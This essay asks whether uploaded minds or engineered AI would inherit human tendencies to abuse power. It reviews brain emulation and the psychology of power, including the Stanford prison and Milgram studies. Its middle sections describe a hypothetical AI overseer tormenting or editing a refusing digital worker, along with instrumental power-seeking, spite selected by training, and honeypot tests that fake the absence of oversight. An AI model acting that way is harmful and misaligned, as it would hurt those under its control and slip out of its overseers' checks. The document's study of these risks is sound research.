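# Would uploaded minds or AI inherit the human tendency to abuse power?

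## What would it mean for a digital mind to inherit human cruelty?

People who hold power over others sometimes exploit, humiliate or hurt them. Researchers have asked whether minds that run on computers would do the same once they controlled people or one another. The question covers two very different kinds of mind. An upload is a copy of a human brain and might inherit human failings. An engineered AI is designed by people, who train it on human writing and set its goals. Any of these could leave it with tendencies that resemble human ones, even though it isn't a copy of one person's brain.

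### Uploads and engineered AI

An upload is a digital mind made by copying the working structure of one person's brain, a technique called whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in fine detail, then building a software model faithful enough to act much as that brain would have acted. They worked from the hypothesis that the builders need not understand the brain as a whole if they have a complete record of its small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If that is right, engineers could carry over a person's temper, or a taste for humiliating subordinates, without knowing where in the model it lay or how to remove it.

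Nobody has uploaded a person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain but identify no method that records every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and mapping all its synapses is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to a University of Warwick account of research on "digital twin" brains. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more hopeful about the longer run, with the first human brain on a computer expected within the next few decades.

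An engineered AI is a system that people design or train without copying any one person's brain. The most familiar kind is the language model, which learns to predict text, mostly written by people, and is then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. Because a language model can imitate a particular person, it is easy to confuse with an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An upload of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because it behaves like the original person for the same internal reasons. This difference matters a good deal for questions about power, because a diarist who never commanded anyone has left little record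 of how they would do it, but their brain may already contain whatever would determine how they would act.

"Digital mind" covers both uploads and engineered AI and leaves open whether either is conscious. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discussed them together and listed abilities they would have that biological minds lack, such as copying themselves and modifying their own motivations. A digital mind that starts out with a human vice therefore need not keep it, though either it would have to want to change or someone else would have to change it.

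### Where the question came from

The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked the pseudonymous writer Gwern what academic psychology had found about people in positions of power. The resulting 2012 literature review, *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, listed findings that powerful people more readily ignore suffering, use others as means and behave aggressively. Gwern warned that most of these findings came from small samples in university settings, where the power at stake was slight or only suggested to the participants. When a reader asked what the review was for, Gwern answered that it seemed relevant to what powerful uploads might do, or future humans generally, if gaps in wealth and power kept widening.

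Another reader extended the point to AI. Some people had argued from game theory that AIs would cooperate with humans because cooperation is advantageous. The reader replied that a party with enough power may gain more by exploiting the weak, and that human behaviour can test this, because if exploitation benefits the powerful, evolution should have shaped human brains to take advantage of it. Uploads might inherit the human tendency to misconduct, but for an AI with no human ancestry, that tendency can only be evidence of what is advantageous, which the AI would have to discover for itself.

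### Tendencies that have not yet shown

A human tendency in a digital mind would be a disposition, a property defined by what the mind would do under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. A glass can therefore be fragile even if it never breaks. Here C is power over others, meaning the capacity to change another's state by giving or withholding resources or by punishing.

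For this reason, good conduct without power is weak evidence that someone would not abuse it. An office clerk who has never supervised anyone may have been courteous for twenty years, but always in situations where rudeness would have led to a complaint or a lost friend. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. The glass does not break when struck, but on the usual view it is as fragile as before, because the packing only blocks the process that would lead from blow to breakage. Rules, colleagues and fear of retaliation may be restraining the clerk in the same way.

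Alternatively, power may create a tendency to abuse it that some people did not have before. The same literature gives the example of a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live the instant something touches it. Before the touch, the wire had no disposition to conduct. Whether power reveals a hidden tendency or creates a new one, an outside observer would see decent behaviour followed by abuse. The distinction makes little difference for an upload, since a faithful copy would carry either the hidden tendency or the susceptibility to acquire one. It matters more for screening candidates before scanning, because a test cannot detect a tendency that does not exist yet.

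Tests of AI systems face the same difficulty, and one remedy is to create the missing condition artificially. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests "honeypots", test environments that tempt a system to act badly towards other agents and include signs that nobody is watching. Investigators can learn more about how a system would use power from a honeypot than from a long record of polite answers to users, who can close the conversation whenever they like.

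### Four kinds of bad treatment

"Abuse of power" lumps together conduct with quite different causes.

Cruelty is harming others because one wants or enjoys their suffering. A guard who trips a prisoner just to watch him fall is cruel.

Callousness is harming others, or letting them be harmed, because their suffering matters little or not at all to the person responsible. For example, a ship's captain might keep a feverish crew working the pumps. He gains nothing from their misery and would be just as content with a healthy crew, but their illness does not affect his decision.

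Exploitation means using others for one's own ends on terms they could refuse if power were equal. An employer who holds a migrant worker's passport and pays half the going wage is exploiting the worker, even if the housing is warm and the food is good.

Threat-driven aggression comes from the fear or anger people feel when they perceive a danger to their safety, status or control. For example, a manager might feel threatened when a junior colleague corrects them in a meeting, and respond by shouting and assigning the colleague a month of night shifts.

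These overlap in practice. The manager's anger may turn into a wish to see the junior suffer, which is cruelty triggered by a threat. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They distinguish a general wish to harm anyone from vengefulness, which is aimed at those who seem to have done wrong. By their account, the general wish is rare in humans, while the desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere. We should therefore expect a mind that inherits human nature to inherit mostly a readiness to hurt people it thinks have done wrong.

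### An overseer and a worker that refuses

Suppose a digital mind, the overseer, has complete control of a digital worker that can suffer. The overseer can pause the worker, copy it, edit its memories, reward it, cause it pain or delete it. The worker cannot leave, and nobody reviews what happens. Halfway through sorting a large archive, the worker refuses to continue.

If the overseer responds with an hour of pain, the act alone does not reveal its motive, but changing the conditions does. If the worker gives in after a minute, an overseer that felt threatened has regained control and its anger should subside, while a cruel one still has a reason to continue. If a painless edit would secure the work with the same resources, a merely callous overseer would have no preference between the edit and the pain. An exploitative overseer might never cause pain, as long as the worker stays at the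 archive without pay or hope of release.

What the overseer would actually do depends on how it came to be as it is.

**Copying a brain.** If the overseer is an upload, the best prediction is that it would do whatever the scanned person would have done with the same control. This prediction covers a range of conduct, since Sandberg and Bostrom allow that noise will make an emulation diverge from the original in detail. Some people would negotiate. Many would take the refusal as an affront, and perceived wrongs provoke human vengefulness. All four kinds of bad treatment are possible, and so is mercy, because the scan would copy sympathy too. The main doubt is how accurate the copy would be. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond. A copy with that part missing or wrong might be angrier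 or colder than the original.

**Building in human-like social drives.** A social drive is an inborn source of reward or distress tied to other people, such as sympathy, spite or the wish for approval. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint from the Astera Institute, divides the brain into a part that starts from random settings and learns, and a part that genes specify. It places the social instincts, which give rise to compassion and friendship but also to spite, in the genetically specified part. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post in a series on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes working out how these instincts operate as one path to safe AI. The hope is that an overseer with such instincts would find the worker's distress unpleasant, and so have its own reason to try persuasion first. But kindness and malice may share machinery. *Social drives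 1* treats them as products of a single "compassion / spite circuit" and splits its output into several rewards, including one for sympathy and one for schadenfreude, which is pleasure in another's misfortune. An overseer with the whole circuit might be gentle with a worker it regards as a friend and vindictive towards one it regards as an enemy. If the designers managed to install sympathy alone, the predicted behaviour would be much milder.

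*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters during their first training on text. Later training draws out and refines one of these characters, or personas, called the Assistant. On this view, the overseer would treat the worker as its persona would. A considerate assistant would ask why the worker had stopped. If the situation resembled a prison story and the model took on the role of warden, it could draw on many accounts of cruel wardens in human fiction and history. Models could also pick up subtler habits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists vengefulness, the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and self-serving judgements of fairness as human patterns that might worsen conflict if models learned them.

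We don't know whether a model that plays a cruel warden wants or enjoys anything, but the worker's hour of pain would be the same either way. Instructions also make the model's dispositions harder to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but breaks whenever anyone strikes it, because a man within earshot hates the sound and tears the dish apart. Similarly, a model that torments the worker only because it was instructed to may be disposed to obey rather than to torment.

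**Arriving at similar conduct through goals.** Similar conduct that arises from a system's goals is inherited only in a loose sense, because nothing human needs to pass into the system. An overseer that wants the archive sorted, and gives the worker's suffering no weight, would treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for the easiest way around it. It might restore a copy of the worker saved before the refusal, or edit out the objection. It would use pain if pain worked best and stop when pain stopped working. It might also keep control over the worker because control helps with almost any goal. This is instrumental power-seeking, which differs from a dominance drive, the motive to stand above others by force or intimidation for its own sake. The likely result is callousness and exploitation without cruelty. That may be no comfort to the worker, since the overseer has no anger that could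 subside.

**Cruelty through selection.** Competition could produce something closer to real malice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that evolution plausibly favoured aggression and spite in humans, and that training could favour them in AI if developers select systems for how well they perform relative to others, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. The models' initial dispositions seem to matter too. The paper describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could adopt successful strategies. Claude models kept cooperating at around 80 to 90 per cent, GPT-4 models began near 70 and declined, and Gemini models often fell below 60. These were 2024 models, and none had command of another, so the experiment is evidence about differences in disposition between models and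 only indirectly about the overseer.

Macé and colleagues describe how training might select for spite itself. An agent known to punish at its own expense gets more compliance from others, so training may reward a system that values punishment for its own sake. In their toy case, which closely fits the overseer, training settles into a state where the threat of endless retaliation keeps every agent in line. Because no agent defects, the threat is never carried out, and training never corrects its excess. The worker's refusal could then be the first the overseer has met, and the retaliation would have no set end.

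## Does power make ordinary people treat those beneath them badly?

An upload put in charge of others would act largely as the scanned person would have. Most people have never held much power over anyone, so psychologists have given volunteers a little power and watched what they did. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt", and the early experiments seemed to support him. Several of the best-known experiments have since turned out to be much weaker evidence than they first appeared, and the remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than Acton's.

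### Supervisors who could punish

The American psychologist David Kipnis published one of the first experiments, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. Twenty-eight business students each managed a simulated company and supervised workers they could not see. Kipnis had invented the workers and fixed their output in advance, so any difference in how managers judged them had to come from the managers. Half of the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the rest could only use persuasion.

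*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that in Kipnis's study, managers with sanctions made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32 of these (16 per cent) relied on persuasion. Managers without sanctions always used persuasion, but they had no other means of influence. That difference doesn't explain Kipnis's other results as easily. Managers with sanctions rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Managers without sanctions were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. When asked whether they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke, 79 per cent of managers without sanctions (about 11 of 14) were interested, compared with 35 per cent of those with sanctions (about 5 of 14).

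These results suggest that power can lead to contempt without malice. A manager who has just offered a raise can attribute the next good batch of work to the raise. The manager then takes the credit and starts to see the worker as something that just responds to money. But the sample was tiny, and using a power that the experimenter has just granted is hardly abusing it. Nobody in the experiment suffered or was presented as suffering.

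MacLellan searched for a replication and asked several specialists, but found none, so he ran a small pilot with seven students. Only one of the four who had sanctions threatened to dock a worker's pay, and MacLellan suggested that management norms had softened since 1972. But all four offered their workers a raise, and Kipnis's count of sanctions included rewards as well as punishments, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. Seven people are also too few to settle the matter.

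Economists have studied situations closer to real exploitation. In *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012) paired senior and junior players for a fixed number of rounds and let the seniors coerce the juniors. The seniors repeatedly tried to exploit them. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2021) separates a leader's number of followers from the ability to enforce one's will on them, two things a boss usually has together. Leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principle, and those with more power to enforce their will behaved more selfishly.

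The effect may also occur in ordinary offices. The management researcher Trevor Foulk and colleagues followed 108 managers for ten working days. On half of those days, the managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other half they did a neutral one. The results largely fit Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. Because the study compared each manager's behavior across the two kinds of days, differences in character between powerful and powerless people cannot explain the results.

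In one experiment, participants had to choose tasks for a partner from a list of ten. Some had the respectable title "Idea Producer" and the rest were called "Worker", according to Gizmodo's *A little power corrupts way more than absolute control*. Those with the lowly title chose more demeaning tasks, such as making the partner bark like a dog three times. Adam Galinsky, one of the researchers, told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that power leads people to belittle others when it exceeds their status. On this account, they feel looked down on, which is a kind of threat, and power lets them act on that feeling.

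### Hearing about someone else's pain

In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) tested whether powerful people respond less to others' suffering. They paired 118 undergraduates with strangers of the same sex, sat them about two feet apart, and wired them to heart monitors. The partners took turns speaking for about five minutes each about an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. The most common subject was death or serious illness, followed by break-ups and family conflict.

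Before the conversations, participants rated their power in their relationships, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want". Among listeners who felt low in power, distress rose with the speaker's distress (a standardised slope of 0.36), and so did compassion (0.31). Among listeners who felt powerful, neither slope differed reliably from zero (−0.02 for distress and −0.19 for compassion). Independent raters judged that the powerful listeners had heard the more intense stories, so milder stories don't explain their weaker response.

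Van Kleef and colleagues considered three explanations. Powerful listeners might have started in a better mood, but the result remained after the researchers adjusted for mood. They might have failed to notice the speaker's distress, but they judged it about as accurately as the less powerful listeners did. Motivation fitted best. Powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the speaker, and once the researchers adjusted for this interest, the less powerful listeners no longer showed a greater response. The heart recordings also supported this explanation. As the speaker became more upset, powerful listeners showed more of a pattern associated with calming oneself.

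The finding fits callousness rather than cruelty, since these listeners could tell that someone was in pain and were less moved by it, but nothing suggests that they enjoyed it. It also concerns people who feel powerful in general. No listener could reward or punish the speaker, and the researchers did not assign anyone to a powerful role. Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledged that people who rate themselves as powerful may already have plenty of friends and little interest in a stranger.

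### One rule for others

Powerful people may also hold others to rules that they break themselves. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported five experiments with Dutch students, most of which used priming, a brief cue meant to induce a certain frame of mind. In the first, 61 students wrote about a time they had felt either powerful or powerless. Half of them then judged how acceptable it was to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in a private cubicle and reported the result, which set how many lottery tickets they received. Honest reports would have averaged about 50. Students primed with power reported higher rolls than those primed with powerlessness, so they had presumably cheated more. Among the students who judged overstated expenses, those primed with power were harsher, although this difference fell just short of the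 usual threshold for statistical significance.

The next three experiments were about speeding when late, hiding spare-time wages from the tax authorities, and keeping a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned. In each, some students rated how acceptable it would be to do this themselves, and others rated the same act by somebody else. Among students who played a prime minister in the speeding experiment, the average rating was 7.63 out of 9 for their own speeding and 6.33 for another person's. Among those who played civil servants, the averages were almost the same, at 7.23 for their own speeding and 7.33 for another person's.

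In the last experiment, 105 students recalled having high or low power that they either were or were not entitled to. Those who recalled legitimate high power again judged themselves more leniently, rating keeping the bicycle as more acceptable for themselves (6.90) than for another person (5.09). Those who recalled illegitimate high power rated it as less acceptable for themselves (3.87) than for others (6.00). Lammers and colleagues concluded that powerful people bend the rules for themselves because they feel entitled to their position. If they are right, a supervisor who doubts his right to the job may judge himself more severely than he judges his staff.

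There are reasons to be cautious about that reversal. The experiment had eight conditions, so each average came from about thirteen students. Each student judged either their own act or someone else's, so the hypocrisy is a difference between groups, not a double standard observed in any one student. Diederik Stapel, one of the three researchers, was also later found to have fabricated data in many other studies. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes Lammers as saying that the committee investigating the fraud cleared all his joint work with Stapel on power, because Lammers and other colleagues had collected the data.

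### Why power might change people

The most influential explanation of such findings is the approach and inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. In this theory, powerful people have more resources and opportunities, and fewer people can stop or punish them (Guinote, 2017, *How Power Affects People*, a review of the field). These conditions activate the behavioural approach system, the part of human motivation that responds to possible rewards. This system draws attention to rewards, lifts mood, makes thinking quicker and more automatic, and loosens restraint. People without power live with more threats and punishments, which activate the behavioural inhibition system. This second system interrupts what they are doing and makes them watchful and anxious.

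Most people sometimes have impulses to interrupt, take the bigger share or snap at someone slow, but they usually suppress them because others might object. Powerful people have less reason to worry about objections and feel less of the anxiety that would make them think twice, so they are more likely to act on these impulses. The theory therefore predicts selfishness and neglect, but it gives no reason to expect that powerful people would want others to suffer unless they already did.

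Guinote agrees that power activates the approach system but doubts that this makes people crave pleasure. When researchers offered a choice between a small sum now and a larger one later, people with power were more willing to wait, whereas a simple craving for reward would have made them less willing. Guinote proposes that power makes people pursue whatever goal is uppermost in their minds, usually the goal of their job. Business managers in 15 countries consistently ranked growth of the business as their most important goal. A supervisor with a target sees an employee mainly as a help or a hindrance in meeting it. People with power then overlook other people's needs, which Guinote regards as a lasting risk of having power.

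### Does power reveal what was already there?

A rival view is that power mostly exposes the values and habits people already have. Guinote describes an experiment in which observers watched videos of groups working together without knowing which groups had power. They rated members of the powerful groups as varying more in personality than members of the other groups. If power pushed everyone towards the same bad behaviour, its holders should have become more alike.

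Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested the idea directly in 2001. They measured whether students attended to what others need in relationships (a communal outlook) or kept track of what each side gives and gets (an exchange outlook). The students then divided tasks between themselves and an absent participant. When given power, exchange-minded students left more of the work to the absent person, while communal students took on more themselves. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012 for moral identity, the importance people attach to being a moral person. Power made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. Guinote reports that in a study of 73 organisations, chief executives with a strong sense of social responsibility led more ethically.

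The effect of power also depends on the setting. Managers in simulated companies organised around people paid more attention to their subordinates than managers in companies organised around products. Guinote also reports that participants with power were more generous than others in tasks that called for helping and more selfish in tasks that offered personal gain.

The view that power reveals character can explain almost any behaviour afterwards, since whether a boss is kind or a bully, we can say that power revealed it. Studies like Chen's avoid this problem by measuring the trait first. But even if the view is right, power could still make people more selfish in general, as Acton expected. This would happen if most people lean slightly towards their own interests and normally correct for it, and power removes the need to. Guinote accepts that power magnifies such common biases and mentions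 an early sign of them in five-year-olds. Children in a high-ranking position gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking children did, even when the researchers had assigned the ranks.

### Guards and prisoners

Most of the public sees the Stanford prison experiment as the proof that power corrupts. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and colleagues built a mock prison in a university basement. They recruited young men through a newspaper advertisement, chose 24 who seemed healthy and stable, and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and had them sleep on concrete. Several prisoners broke down and left early. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He concluded that the situation had turned ordinary men into tyrants.

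Even by Zimbardo's own account, only about a third of the guards were hostile and inventive in humiliating prisoners. Others were strict but kept to the rules, and a few did small favours for the prisoners. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* similarly argues that power does not corrupt everyone equally.

For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), the researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants. He showed that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. Much of the regime came from a mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run a few months earlier, and one of those students served as warden at Stanford. The guards thought their job was to help produce results about the prisoners, and did not know that they were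 subjects too. On a surviving recording, the warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher, arguing that the study might help prison reform. The harshest guard, Dave Eshelman, has said he was playing a part modelled on a film character.

Zimbardo answered the critics in a public statement in 2018, and he and Craig Haney, another of the original researchers, replied again in a psychology journal in 2020. They maintained that telling guards to be firm was not telling them to be cruel. No one had told the guards which humiliations to use, they argued, and some went far beyond anything the staff had suggested. They added that real prison guards also receive orders and training, so coaching might make the simulation more realistic. This reply has some force, because the guards' inventiveness does need explaining, and guards who were playing a part are still responsible for the real distress they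 caused. But accepting it means giving up the claim that made the experiment famous, that the role of guard alone was enough to produce the abuse. Once the staff had asked the guards to be tough for a good cause, nobody could tell how much of the abuse came from having power and how much from trying to please the staff.

The Stanford experiment may also have attracted unusual volunteers. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, identical except that only one mentioned prison life. The men who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other. Random assignment at Stanford made the guards comparable to the prisoners, but it could not make either group typical of men in general.

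Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock-prison experiment in December 2001, filmed by the BBC. They assigned five men to be guards and ten to be prisoners, and did not coach the guards. The guards disliked their role, disagreed over how to use their authority and often tried not to use it. The prisoners became more united, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Guards and prisoners then set up a self-governing commune. It soon struggled to deal with members who broke its rules, and a group of participants began planning a much harsher regime with themselves as guards. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day, before the group could impose it.

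Reicher and Haslam concluded that people don't automatically become tyrannical when given a role. They become oppressive when they identify with a group whose aims seem to require it, and members of a failing group may find tyranny attractive. Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. The filming raises a serious objection, since men who know that millions will watch them have an unusual reason to behave well. The objection is weaker for the men who wanted to rule at the end, because they were being filmed too. A study of fifteen men in one prison can't establish how guards usually behave, but it does show that the role of guard doesn't always produce brutality.

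### Obeying orders is different

People often cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments alongside the Stanford prison experiment as evidence of human cruelty. In the first, published in 1963, 40 men came to a laboratory at Yale for what they believed was a study of memory. Each was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The other man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter responded with as many as four set prompts, from a request to continue to a statement that the participant had no other choice. Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously.

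Later researchers have repeated much of this, but for ethical reasons they stopped at about 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out in some of Milgram's versions. In Jerry Burger's replication, published in 2009, 70 per cent of 70 American adults were ready to go on past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent condition. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 participants pressed the last of ten switches. These results show that willingness to go on under pressure was not peculiar to Milgram's laboratory, though not how many people would go to 450 volts today. Some doubt remains because Gina Perry and colleagues, who analysed Milgram's records in 2020, found that participants who thought the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

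Psychologists still disagree about why people continued. Milgram thought that they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and handed him responsibility for their actions. Haslam and Reicher argue that participants identified with the scientific project and believed they were doing something worthwhile. They point out that the prompt most like an order, which told participants they had no choice, worked worst. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard it continued. But this prompt always came last, after three others had failed, so only the most determined refusers heard it. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney addressed this problem in 2014 by giving different people different prompts, and again found that appeals to science worked better than orders. But their participants were choosing insulting words for groups of people in photographs,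 which is much less serious than shocking a man who has stopped answering. The distress of Milgram's participants also suggests that many of them remained conflicted about continuing, even if they believed in the project.

On either explanation, the participants were not abusing power of their own. They controlled the switches, but somebody else had set the aim, demanded the next shock and offered to take responsibility. In another version, Milgram let 40 participants choose the shock level themselves on every trial. Thirty-eight never went beyond 150 volts, and only one went to 450. These participants had nearly the same power over the victim as the original ones, and almost all of them used it mildly. Milgram's work is therefore good evidence that ordinary people will harm others for an authority or a cause, and some evidence that most will not when left to decide for themselves. Given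 Le Texier's discoveries, the Stanford guards look more like Milgram's original participants than like men corrupted by their own authority.

### What has survived replication

Much of the laboratory research since 2003 rests on priming, which has done poorly under closer examination. One problem is that participants can often guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Someone who has just written about being powerful and then answers questions about taking risks may connect the two. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in an online experiment with 1,632 participants, comparing priming with giving people control over resources. According to the study's data record, *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, power slightly increased risk-taking on a measure with nothing at stake but had no significant effect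 on either of two measures with real consequences. The experiment concerned risk, not mistreatment, but many studies of power and morality use the same primes and ask equally hypothetical questions.

Sometimes the prime does not make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. In the first two, neither writing about a powerful experience nor a word task significantly changed participants' sense of power or their concern for their reputation. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) found that the effect depends on how easily people can recall a powerful experience, which could explain why some replications fail. It would also mean that much of the laboratory effect comes from the act of remembering, which people who actually hold power, such as prison governors, do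 not need to do to feel in charge.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the hypocrisy experiments. Their measure of hypocrisy came from earlier work by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, who found in 2007 that people excuse wrongs by members of their own group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, 2024) repeated that work with 610 people, and the replication database FORRT lists the result as a failure. That experiment concerned group membership, so its failure does not refute the claim about power, but it does make five small studies in the same style look less secure.

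The most relevant recent summary is Zhu, He and Sun's (2024) meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, which combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, to test whether temporarily feeling powerful changes how much people help others. On average, feeling powerful had no significant effect. This average did not depend on participants' age, sex or culture, on how researchers had induced the feeling of power, or on whether a study had been published. It did depend on how visible the helpful act was to others and on the kind of appeal for help. An average near zero could mean that power doesn't affect generosity, or that it makes some people kinder and others meaner in roughly equal measure. Either way, the result is evidence against a general decline in helping. But people who feel powerful might help others as much as usual and still exploit a subordinate.

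The approach and inhibition theory has fared somewhat better. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 results from 154 papers published between 2003 and 2023. Having power made people feel powerful, and feeling powerful went with more approach behaviour and less inhibition, as the theory predicts. But having power also directly increased inhibition, which would make sense if a real position brought duties and scrutiny along with freedom. A prime makes people feel powerful without giving them those duties, so laboratory studies may have made the powerful look less restrained than they are.

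The evidence that power reduces compassion is mixed. Annika Scholl and colleagues contrast Van Kleef's result with a 2009 finding by Marianne Schmid Mast and others that power made people more sensitive to others' feelings. They conclude that researchers should not assume power affects everyone the same way. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, likewise write that the consequences of power are not always predictably negative. They also note that people who seek power may differ from those who don't. Misconduct among politicians or executives may therefore partly reflect the kind of people who seek those jobs.

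Findings may also differ partly because researchers study different kinds of power. Many questionnaires and primes mix power over other people with control over one's own life, and people mostly seek power to get that control, according to Guinote. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* argues that only power over others goes with aggression and exploitation. If so, studies that mix the two will underestimate how much aggression and exploitation occur when one person can punish another.

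### A conditional tendency

The human evidence suggests that how people treat those beneath them when given power depends on the person and the situation. Some exploit or neglect them, others behave as before, and a few take more care. Briefly feeling powerful has almost no effect on minor kindnesses, on average. There is better evidence that power can encourage selfishness when the power is real and the holder stands to gain, as in the experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues, but there are far fewer studies of that kind.

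Accountability is probably the most important condition. Guinote describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly divided resources between themselves and others. Having power made them take more, but they divided the resources more fairly when recipients gave candid feedback and took still more when recipients were compliant. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) trace such restraint far back in human history. Subordinates could form alliances and gossip, so leaders needed a good reputation to stay in charge. On this view, much of the decency of powerful people is a response to what their subordinates can do. If subordinates lose their means of complaint, that part of the decency may disappear too, while restraint that comes from conscience or affection should last longer.

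The evidence is stronger for some of the four kinds of bad treatment than for others. The behavior of Van Kleef's listeners and Guinote's goal-driven managers is evidence of callousness, and that of the senior players in the coercion experiment is evidence of exploitation. The participants with lowly titles who made others bark like dogs may have been reacting to a threat to their standing. There is very little evidence that power makes ordinary people want others to suffer. The Stanford guards are weak evidence for it because the staff had urged them to be tough, and Milgram's participants mostly chose mild shocks when they could set the level themselves.

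All of these experiments gave people limited power for a short time, with a researcher there to stop them. No ethics committee would let anyone hold complete and permanent control over a person who could not leave, so any claim about how ordinary people would behave with that much control is an extrapolation. They would also not be accountable to anyone, and accountability is the restraint with the strongest evidence behind it.

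## Where do human threat and dominance responses come from?

Accountability matters only if powerful people would otherwise abuse their power. Ordinary self-interest might be enough to make them do so, since anyone with a goal and no opposition is likely to take whatever helps. But humans may also have evolved a desire to dominate others and a tendency to react with fear and anger when their position is threatened. Researchers have looked for the origin of these responses in the lives of early humans, and for their physical basis in the brain and hormones.

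### An appetite that nobody plans to have

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gave an evolutionary explanation in his 2008 essay *Why Does Power Corrupt?* A chief who used his position to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat would leave more descendants than one who did not, so any inherited tendency to behave this way once in charge would spread.

But a man who wants to become chief can't announce that plan, and people don't lie well enough to hide it reliably. He has nothing to hide if he sincerely believes that the present leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for the good of the tribe. Evolution could therefore favour people who are honest idealists until they gain power and then exploit it.

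Animals carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce without having reproduction as a goal, much as people enjoy sugar without thinking about famine. A young revolutionary likewise needs no secret plan, even an unconscious one, to end up abusing power. On Yudkowsky's account, he already has the brain circuits that will make power feel good, but he has never been in the situation that activates them. Once he is, he will feel that he deserves several wives.

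Yudkowsky concluded that people who abuse power are not "evil mutants", because the rest of us have the same circuits. But he did not think the temptation was irresistible. *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt*, a later discussion of his essay, sums it up as the view that power corrupts humans for simple evolutionary reasons, and that people can overcome them.

His most direct evidence was his own experience. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he began writing about how it felt. As he wrote, he realised that he could tell only his own side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that lasted a few minutes, which he interpreted as the circuit switching on. But he was also thinking about someone who had hurt him, so the pleasure could equally have come from the prospect of revenge.

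### Whether status paid in children

Yudkowsky accepted that others might call his account a just-so story, a plausible but untested story about evolution. Its starting point, that status helped men reproduce, can be tested at least roughly. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results and found that men of high status did have more wives, more surviving children or other signs of reproductive success, but the association was weak. The average effect size was 0.19, compared with 0.80 among other primates. An effect size of 0.19 is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.19, so status would account for about 4 per cent of the differences in reproductive success between men.

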